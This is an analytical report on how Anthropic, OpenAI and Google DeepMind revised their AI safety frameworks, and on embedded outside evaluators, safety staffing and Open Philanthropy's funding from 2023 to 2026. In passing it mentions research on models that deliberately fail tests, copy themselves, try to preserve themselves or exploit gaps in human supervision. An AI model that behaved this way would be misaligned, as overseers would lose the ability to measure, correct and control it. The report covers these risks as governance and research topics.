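Anthropic loosened its testing rules and widened the escape clause three weeks before Trump's election, so the federal retreat did not start the loosening. Those changes fit Karnofsky's account that the original policy was a first draft that needed correcting. But he began pushing in February 2025 for what became version 3.0, within weeks of Trump revoking Biden's order. He had also just started working at Anthropic full time, which would explain the timing equally well.

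Weak regulation seems to have been necessary for Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, but to have had little influence on the rest of the rewrite. If a law had required every developer to secure its weights against states before going further, Anthropic could have stopped to do so without falling behind. Karnofsky's main objection to pausing is that rivals would carry on, and a binding law would have removed it. Under strong regulation, the tests would still have been just as ambiguous, and Anthropic would probably still have wanted Risk Reports and achievable goals.

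One commenter objected that Europe's code and the American state laws already hold large developers to their safety frameworks, and asked what further regulation would have kept Anthropic to its promise. Part of the answer is that each company still largely sets its own standard, so these rules would not bind Anthropic's rivals to the same pause.

### A promise on which people had relied

Critics outside the company focused less on its motives than on the expectations it had created. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that provides an online forum and a venue for the field, recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees told him that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. When he complained that Anthropic was pushing AI forward after giving the impression that it would not, they answered that the RSP, unlike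 those vague assurances, was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. Habryka thinks a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Others said that people had chosen careers because of the RSP.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, that the escape clause was in the text, and that his own writing had always treated these commitments as a route to regulation. He says he has seen few concrete examples of who promised what to whom. He also disputes that revising the policy was easy, since it took him a year. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent, and directs the charge at other employees.

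The critics have the better case about what the policy led people to believe, because the "public commitment" was in the opening sentence and the escape clause was in a footnote. It is harder to say whether Anthropic should have kept the promise anyway. Williams and Freund see three options: keep it and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, partly because they never expected Anthropic to pause. But they also think that ending the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

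Some critics pointed to financial incentives. Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing that would make its leaders very rich, and Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This is a good reason to discount his judgement that a pause would have been a mistake, but less reason to doubt his account of the classifiers and the security work, because that account does not flatter the company much.

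A related complaint was that Anthropic treated political will as something it could not influence. On this view, if the company could not make AI safe without regulation, it should have been saying so as loudly as possible. Karnofsky did write that the matter could not be left to the companies, but one reader was dismayed to find this in a single sentence deep in a very long post. In June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and data on jobs because lawmakers had been hard to persuade. He acknowledged that these measures were not enough.

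### Did the strategy take 60% of the field?

Besides the broken promise, Habryka blames the strategy of conditional commitments for taking up most of the field's talent and funding. In 2023, he says, the field had to choose between this strategy and asking governments directly to slow AI down, for instance by limiting the computing power used in training. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research developed tests to show when a commitment's conditions had been met, and people in companies and governments worked on what should happen then. When another researcher suggested that he was exaggerating, Habryka put the share at around 60%.

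Habryka offered this as an impression, and the other researcher pointed out that many people had kept working on techniques to understand or reduce misalignment, as Redwood Research did. Habryka agreed, but thought that few places outside the AI companies did such work, and he seems to have left the companies out of his estimate. If Anthropic alone employs more than half of the field's talent weighted by skill, as *Have we already lost?* estimates, then 60% of the remainder is less than 30% of the whole field.

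The estimate also depends on what counts as part of the plan. The same researcher thought that METR and Apollo had both moved away from the plan at least a year earlier. A METR employee said the group's purpose was to find out how dangerous AI systems are and explain this neutrally, so that the world is not taken by surprise. This work is useful whether or not a company has promised to act on the results. The employee added that only two or three of METR's staff had left full-time technical safety jobs to join. Someone else, who recognised about half the names on the staff list from years around the field, argued that most of those people would otherwise be working on similar projects, though the list alone can't show this.

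Even if the 60% is right, the strategy was a mistake only if the alternative would have worked better. Karnofsky has seen almost no political appetite for limiting the size of training runs, and more for rules based on conditions. He thinks the last three years have been an even bigger blow to campaigns for an immediate pause. Habryka never expected much support that early, and thought in February 2026 that politics had gone about as well as he had predicted in 2023, or slightly better. The bills and open letters of the following months fit his forecast rather well. But they came after AI had become far more capable, and might have come regardless of what the field had funded.

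### Evaluators, delays and a request for laws

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China.

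Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff now had such access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can demand narrow cuts to their reports but cannot veto the reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

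No law required any of this. The White House accord of 29 September recommended outside auditors, but Amodei had published his essay more than two weeks earlier. So evaluators found a role inside the companies without the regulation that the 2023 plan had relied on. They still lack the power of bank examiners, who have a regulator's backing. Independence is also a problem because the field is so small. METR helped invent these policies, and Karnofsky has warned that many Anthropic employees have friends in the safety community and could become major donors to the kind of nonprofit that might review the company.

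The February decision drew criticism just before Anthropic's shares began trading. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the signatures show wide distrust of Anthropic but no agreement on what it should do. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from about the same time that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, and includes criticism from the institute's chair, Max Tegmark.

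Twelve days after the statement, Amodei (2026) set out what he wanted from Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and give the government some control over the pace of the field, including the power to block risky training. He still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and to leave companies' existing liability for harm intact. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with both points but called the safety standard the company is trying to spread woefully inadequate.

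These requests go well beyond the transparency laws that Anthropic had favoured until then. Amodei attributes his change of mind to the speed of AI progress. Democrats were also about to take control of Congress, so the company could hope for more than it could a year earlier.

Anthropic had also slowed down on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

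In February Karnofsky had written that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Strictly speaking, he may still be right, since Anthropic presented the delay as a precaution, not as something its policy required. But the delay weakens the argument that a company in a close race can't risk a pause, and it supports his claim that a developer can hold back without having promised to. Critics still worry that Anthropic alone decides when to hold back and for how long.

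Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer so small that it nearly left him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its most dangerous stage, in which case the waits would add 12 weeks in total.

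Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long.

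## Safety framework revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

By the time Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had revised their safety frameworks. In early 2025, both added wording that made some safeguards depend on what rivals did, but both have since tightened other parts of their frameworks.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out seven weeks after Biden signed his executive order on AI. Aleksander Madry, who led the new Preparedness team, described the framework to US senators while the company was still writing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta version on 15 April 2025, twelve weeks after Trump revoked the order.

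| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for release | Risk no higher than medium once safeguards are in place | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | Risk no higher than high once safeguards are in place | At the critical level, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
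| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before each major release; earlier if forecasts justify it |
| Versions fine-tuned for misuse | Tested for each danger | Tested where the expected access calls for it, such as a release of the weights |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks they are warranted and feasible |
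| Emergency drills | At least once a year | "Deprioritized" |
| Careless rivals | Not mentioned | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, contrasted the new rule on release with the old limit of "medium" risk. The rules differ less than this suggests, because the 2023 version already let OpenAI release a model with high-risk abilities if safeguards brought the risk down to medium. The change was in how OpenAI checks those safeguards. It used to run the same tests again on the protected model, a method it came to regard as flawed. It now assesses each safeguard separately and writes up the results for an internal Safety Advisory Group. This is probably a better way to find weak safeguards, but it replaces a score with a judgement, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group under both versions.

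*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, makes a similar complaint. He found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so in his view it "isn't much of a commitment".

The 2025 revision made the threshold for biological weapons harder to reach and the critical threshold for cyberattacks easier to reach. In 2023, a model counted as high-risk if it helped an expert develop a new kind of biological weapon, even a weak one. Under the 2025 version, help with a new weapon counts only if the weapon is highly dangerous, and the model is then rated critical. For cyberattacks, the critical level used to require a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". It now requires this only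 in many well-protected critical systems.

OpenAI removed persuasion because the new framework covers only dangers that meet five tests: they must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It now handles persuasion through usage rules and monitoring for misuse. One safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, pointing out that the 2023 version had included the danger of models able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI could have put persuasion in its new "research categories", which cover dangers it can't yet measure well, such as models that copy themselves or models that deliberately fail tests.

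Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can bring out abilities that a model normally doesn't show or refuses to use. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. The 2025 framework still calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, but it mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when outsiders will get the weights. It also normally exempts fine-tuned versions of a model that was below the high level. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad that it had updated the framework at all. His criticism of the tests seems right, because a test without fine-tuning can underestimate what a determined attacker would get out of a stolen model.

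### If a rival is careless

The most disputed addition to OpenAI's framework applies when another developer releases a system with high or critical capability and weaker safeguards than OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that danger, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival did. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it. OpenAI's safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's, and it must publish enough information to support that claim.

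Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, read the clause as an admission that competition governs the company's decisions and that none of its safety promises are fixed. In the comments Goldman and Kahn printed, neither engaged much with the conditions.

The conditions limit how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but they still allow safeguards to weaken gradually across companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of serious attempts at misuse and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 50%. Attackers will mostly use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that cutting its own figure to 80% adds little overall risk and still leaves it well above the rival. A third company could then make the same argument. If the rival later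 fixes its model, the other two will still have weaker safeguards than before, and the clause does not require OpenAI to restore its old ones.

OpenAI made a public announcement a condition of using the clause, and it does not seem to have made one.

### The framework's first critical model

When OpenAI published the 2025 framework, it expected to revise it again before any of its models reached the critical level. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical abilities in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

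Weeks earlier, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company responded by stopping some training for two weeks, and that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. The controls on Astra came from the framework, but the two-week pause looks like a response to the break-in.

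On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model two days later with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work. The framework had called for a halt until OpenAI specified safeguards for this level. OpenAI worked them out in under four weeks, judged them sufficient itself, and explained them in blog posts while the framework's revision was still pending. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

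Even so, the episode is evidence that a voluntary framework can delay a valuable product. OpenAI was under heavy competitive pressure at the time, yet it tightened its rules instead of using the clause about rivals.

The expanded monitoring also required computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20% of the computing used by the activity being monitored. OpenAI has not published what share of its total computing that activity uses, but if it were a quarter, monitoring would add the equivalent of 5% of the total.

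### Google DeepMind's versions

Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions of the framework. All are built on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards.

| Version | Date | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended security for each level; a first approach to models that deceive their makers |
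| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A level for harmful manipulation; more on models that resist control; explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Earlier "tracked" levels for some dangers; stronger security against misuse |

Google DeepMind (2024) presented the first version of its safety framework as exploratory. The company aimed to implement it by early 2025 and was still considering when to alert outside authorities about a dangerous model.

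Version 2.0, from Google DeepMind (2025), stated explicitly that Google's adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. It recommended these safeguards for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one developer used them. This reasoning is strongest for security, since securing Google's model protects the public less if thieves can steal an equally capable one from a careless company. Version 2.0 also said that Google aimed to share information with governments if a model posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with. Google did not make its safeguards conditional on a government acting first.

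This wording gives Google more freedom than OpenAI's clause, which requires OpenAI to confirm what a particular rival has done, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than that rival's. Google's version 2.0 did not list such conditions. Critics paid far more attention to OpenAI's clause, perhaps because OpenAI stated plainly what it might do. Google's reasoning has lasted, and ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* still notes the company's view that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

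The two later revisions mostly added requirements. Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of version 3.0 described a fuller process for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Version 3.1 uses tracked levels to start assessing a danger before a model reaches the critical point. According to the Substack analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new security standard adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or other private groups. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three types as CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

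On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Three competing developers each delayed or restricted a leading model that summer and autumn. The 2025 clauses covered the opposite case, in which a rival's carelessness would make such restraint pointless.

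### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep a model's risk below these thresholds would not develop or release the model. The companies set their own thresholds, and no one could penalise them for breaking their promises.

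Google published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit and its second six days before the Paris summit. The summits therefore explain the timing of those two versions better than anything in Washington. OpenAI already had a framework from 2023. Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* cited that framework as evidence of progress and announced that a revision would follow later in the year.

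The commitments did spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have done so. But the promise not to build or release an intolerably risky model contained no exception for careless rivals, and the wording that Google and OpenAI added in 2025 is hard to reconcile with that promise. The two companies did not strictly break it, because each sets its own risk threshold and can decide that a rival's release has changed what is tolerable.

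Quick releases raised more direct doubts about the Seoul commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, which Google said it was honouring. The day before it updated its framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that the model was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that such cases showed that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

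### Regulation, competition or faster releases?

Faster releases best explain OpenAI's changes to testing. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Replacing the old trigger for testing, a doubling in computing power, fits this explanation, as does doing less fine-tuning. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the revision came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, replied that automation had let the company strike "a good balance".

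Competition better explains the clause about rivals, and imitation probably helped. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, Google added its wording in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. In footnotes, OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy for two of its new reports and Meta's framework for some of its criteria. Once Anthropic had reserved the right to respond to less careful rivals, the other companies had less reason not to do the same.

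The American retreat from regulation explains less. OpenAI was already working on its revision in February 2025, within weeks of Trump taking office, and was drawing on a year of experience. It did not mention the law among its stated reasons, though a company would be unlikely to say publicly that it had lowered its own requirements because nobody was checking. Biden's order did not require any tests, so its revocation did not free OpenAI from a duty to test fine-tuned models. The order might have mattered more once NIST had finished its testing guidance.

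European law had a clearer influence, and it appears to have increased safety work. Version 3.0 of Google's framework came out seven weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. It added harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess, and its steps for identifying, analysing and accepting risks closely follow the code's. Google may have wanted these changes anyway, but the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence.

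OpenAI met the same demands in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach and that the new document covered legal duties, including California's. The new document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, the new document has no clause about rivals. If OpenAI ever used that clause, it would still have to keep the safeguards that the law requires.

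The law also led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list of risks in the legal document, thirteen months after the company had removed persuasion. The document sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It does not yet test for manipulation the way it tests for weapons, and still prefers to watch for misuse after release.

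### The team that was promised 20%

A safety framework mostly governs tests and safeguards, so OpenAI's Superalignment team is a better guide to how the company divided resources between products and long-term research. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Its goal was to learn within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over those four years.

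The promise applied to a fixed amount of computing power, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, that amount would make up only 2% of it. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Leike resigned that month, writing that the team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members and work to other research groups.

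Weaker expectations of regulation can't explain this. On 21 May, a few days after the news broke, the California Senate passed SB 1047, EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval, and OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments. Newsom didn't veto SB 1047 until four months later, and Biden's order wasn't revoked until eight months later. If the prospect of strict rules had protected long-term safety research, this team should have been most secure in May.

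Competition for computing power inside the company is the more likely cause, and Leike's account supports this. Sutskever had also voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. That conflict probably made it harder for Sutskever's team to get scarce chips.

In its statement for Britain's AI summit in autumn 2023, OpenAI presented its Superalignment team as part of its existing safety work. Seven months later OpenAI disbanded the team, without breaking any rule. The forthcoming rules would not have helped the team much, since they required testing, security and reporting rather than long-term research.

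### Safety staff since 2024

Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes regular figures for its safety staff. The best-known estimate for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there and a critic of the company, who told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had cut the number of people working on the safety of very advanced AI from about 30 to about 16. His estimate leaves out people who test current models or build safeguards for products, whose numbers may well have grown.

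Reorganisations make the numbers even harder to follow. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people now lead the work on each danger. The 2023 framework had required one team to combine all of this work in a monthly report to the company's leaders and board, but the 2025 version had already dropped that requirement.

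Google similarly moved a 90-person responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports the move and says critics feared the team would lose its access to models and its independence. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that these staff assess Gemini for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that their new unit handles public policy and government relations. More regulation would make such a move more attractive, since the people who assess a model now write documents for officials. The move also places them among colleagues whose job is to present Google favorably.

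On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

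Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Three dismissals are little evidence of how OpenAI allocates its resources overall. They could matter more for their effect on the remaining staff, because outside evaluators depend on employees who will speak frankly to them. About five weeks later, OpenAI announced an agreement to let METR work inside the company.

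California's SB 53 protects employees who work on severe risks when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

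## Open Philanthropy's growth in technical safety funding

In a December 2024 post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd wrote that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, relies mainly on Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to investigate and recommend grants.

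Open Philanthropy more than tripled its technical safety grants between 2024 and 2025. Better AI models explain this growth more directly than setbacks in policy do. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the past year's progress on policy "disappointing" and cited the veto of SB 1047. The veto may have had some influence on the growth in technical grants, but Open Philanthropy continued to fund policy work.

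### Early doubts about governance grants

In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's governance programme, explained its reasoning in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. His main difficulty, which he called "sign uncertainty", was that he often couldn't tell whether achieving a policy goal would help or do harm. For example, tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

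Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. The cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm.

Open Philanthropy favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, training for people who might work in policy, and advice to governments and companies. It supported advocacy only for goals its staff had come to think were beneficial. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants since 2015 that were at least partly for governance, 17 of them from 2020. He added that spending fluctuated greatly from year to year, depending on staff time and available opportunities. The preference for research over advocacy therefore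 predates the events of 2023 to 2025, and a change in one year's governance spending need not have a political cause.

### Berger on the veto and the backlash

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, written in March, Berger (2025) said that appetite for AI safety policy was lower in 2024 than in 2023. He pointed to the veto, the US Senate's much-discussed AI forums of 2023, which led to no meaningful legislation, and France's sidelining of safety at the Paris summit. He added that opponents of safety regulation had become better organised and more vocal than he had predicted.

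Berger thought some of this opposition was easy to explain, since AI had become more valuable and had not yet caused large public harms. He also wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped. The original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents, and he thought opposition from supporters of open-source AI had been damaging.

His doubts resemble Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty. If a failed campaign can also strengthen its opponents, a funder should value advocacy less even if its chance of success stays the same. The veto could therefore have made policy grants less attractive by lowering the estimated chance of regulation and raising the estimated risk of a backlash.

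Technical research, by contrast, was "increasingly fruitful". More capable models let researchers look for behaviour that people had long predicted, such as models trying to preserve themselves or exploiting the limits of human supervision. Berger expected the returns to keep growing as researchers became able to test specific predictions and countermeasures.

Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical projects in 2024, a rate he now considered too slow. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and the disappointing results of earlier technical grants, which had made the organisation slow to notice how far advances in models were changing the prospects for research. Open Philanthropy was already running a call for proposals meant to allocate at least $40 million, and possibly much more, within a few months.

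Berger attributed the larger technical team to the growing returns from research. He contrasted policy and technical research in a single sentence, but he did not write that the policy setbacks led to the technical spending. He also expected a new director of government relations to start within about a month, which suggests that the organisation was not abandoning policy. His admission that the funder had been too slow to back technical work makes his account more credible, because it reflects badly on his own organisation.

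### What grew, and by how much

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical safety funding at $46 million for 2024, a little below Berger's earlier round figure, and $157 million for 2025, across more than 200 grants.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from about September 2026, gives totals for a wider portfolio of "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Fieldbuilding means training and supporting people who want to work on these problems. The name implies that the portfolio contains the technical grants, in which case the figures divide as follows:

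| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety grants | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4-fold |
| Rest of the AI portfolio | $122 million | $194 million | 1.6-fold |
| Whole AI portfolio | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1-fold |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | 2.2-fold |
| All the funder's giving, including global health | $650 million | Over $1 billion | Over 1.5-fold |

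Technical grants rose from 27% of Open Philanthropy's AI portfolio to 45%. Funding for the rest of the portfolio also grew by $72 million over the year before, about as fast as the organisation's giving as a whole, so the increase in technical funding did not come from an overall cut to its other AI work.

It is less clear whether "the rest" includes governance. The portfolio's name doesn't mention it, and two other figures suggest that the portfolio's $351 million leaves something out. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote in *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* that it expected that division, which covers AI, biosecurity and forecasting, to give more than $500 million that year. Subtracting $351 million for the AI portfolio and $65 million for biosecurity leaves more than $84 million. Forecasting and other projects probably account for some of that, but governance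 is the obvious candidate for much of the remainder. *AI safety funder bulletin*, an outside tally of public grants, estimated the funder's AI safety giving in 2025 at about $400 million, also more than $351 million.

Some evidence suggests that the portfolio does include governance grants. The post that gives the portfolio totals mentions a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which Muehlhauser helped to recommend, as an example of how fast grantees were growing. In a May 2026 post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the governance team expected all AI grants from Good Ventures to total about $1 billion that year, close to the "over $1 billion" forecast for the portfolio in the later post. On balance, the portfolio probably leaves out at least some governance grants.

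The portfolio's 1.6-fold growth doesn't show whether governance funding rose or fell. The portfolio may not include governance, and if it does, governance grants could still have shrunk while fieldbuilding or security grew quickly. Hypothetically, governance could have fallen from $60 million to $40 million while the other parts rose from $62 million to $154 million. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published annual governance totals for 2023 to 2026, so the change in governance funding relative to technical research can't be calculated.

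The organisation's public grants database doesn't fill the gap because, as Berger warned, it generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. These donors seem to matter more for governance than for most of its work. On a forum for people in the field, a critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied in *lukeprog's quick takes* that this was untrue, including for his own team, and the critic conceded that the share might be substantially lower in governance. The database therefore probably understates governance funding relative to technical safety funding.

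The outside tally has a similar problem. It includes 226 grants from the public lists for 2025, but the technical team alone made more than 200. That would leave at most about 25 for governance and fieldbuilding, so the lists must be missing many grants, either technical ones or governance and fieldbuilding ones.

The categories also overlap, since governance funding can pay for engineers to test models. The governance team supports evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and its call for proposals invited projects on model evaluations and security standards.

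### Policy grants after the veto

Open Philanthropy kept funding policy organisations through the veto and Trump's return to office. It lists two grants to GovAI in November 2024, totalling $1 million, and two in February 2025, totalling about $3.4 million. It also says its governance team recommended a new gift to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center some time after July 2024. But both recipients mainly do research, and the grants may have been renewals that staff had planned long before. They show that governance research kept its funding, but are weak evidence about advocacy.

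In their 2025 essay *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and the organisation's president, Emily Oehlsen, listed SB 53 and a bipartisan federal bill among examples of valuable work, some of which the organisation had funded. They wanted rules in proportion to the risks and were often sceptical of regulation aimed at smaller harms. SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, so their support for it is consistent with lower expectations of what could pass, but it is hard to reconcile with a decision to leave legislation alone.

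In October 2025 the organisation renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI", partly because some people had assumed that it opposed AI in general. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) said that the organisation was not leaving any area of grantmaking or changing how it chose grants, and that it would continue to support technical research, governance and fieldbuilding.

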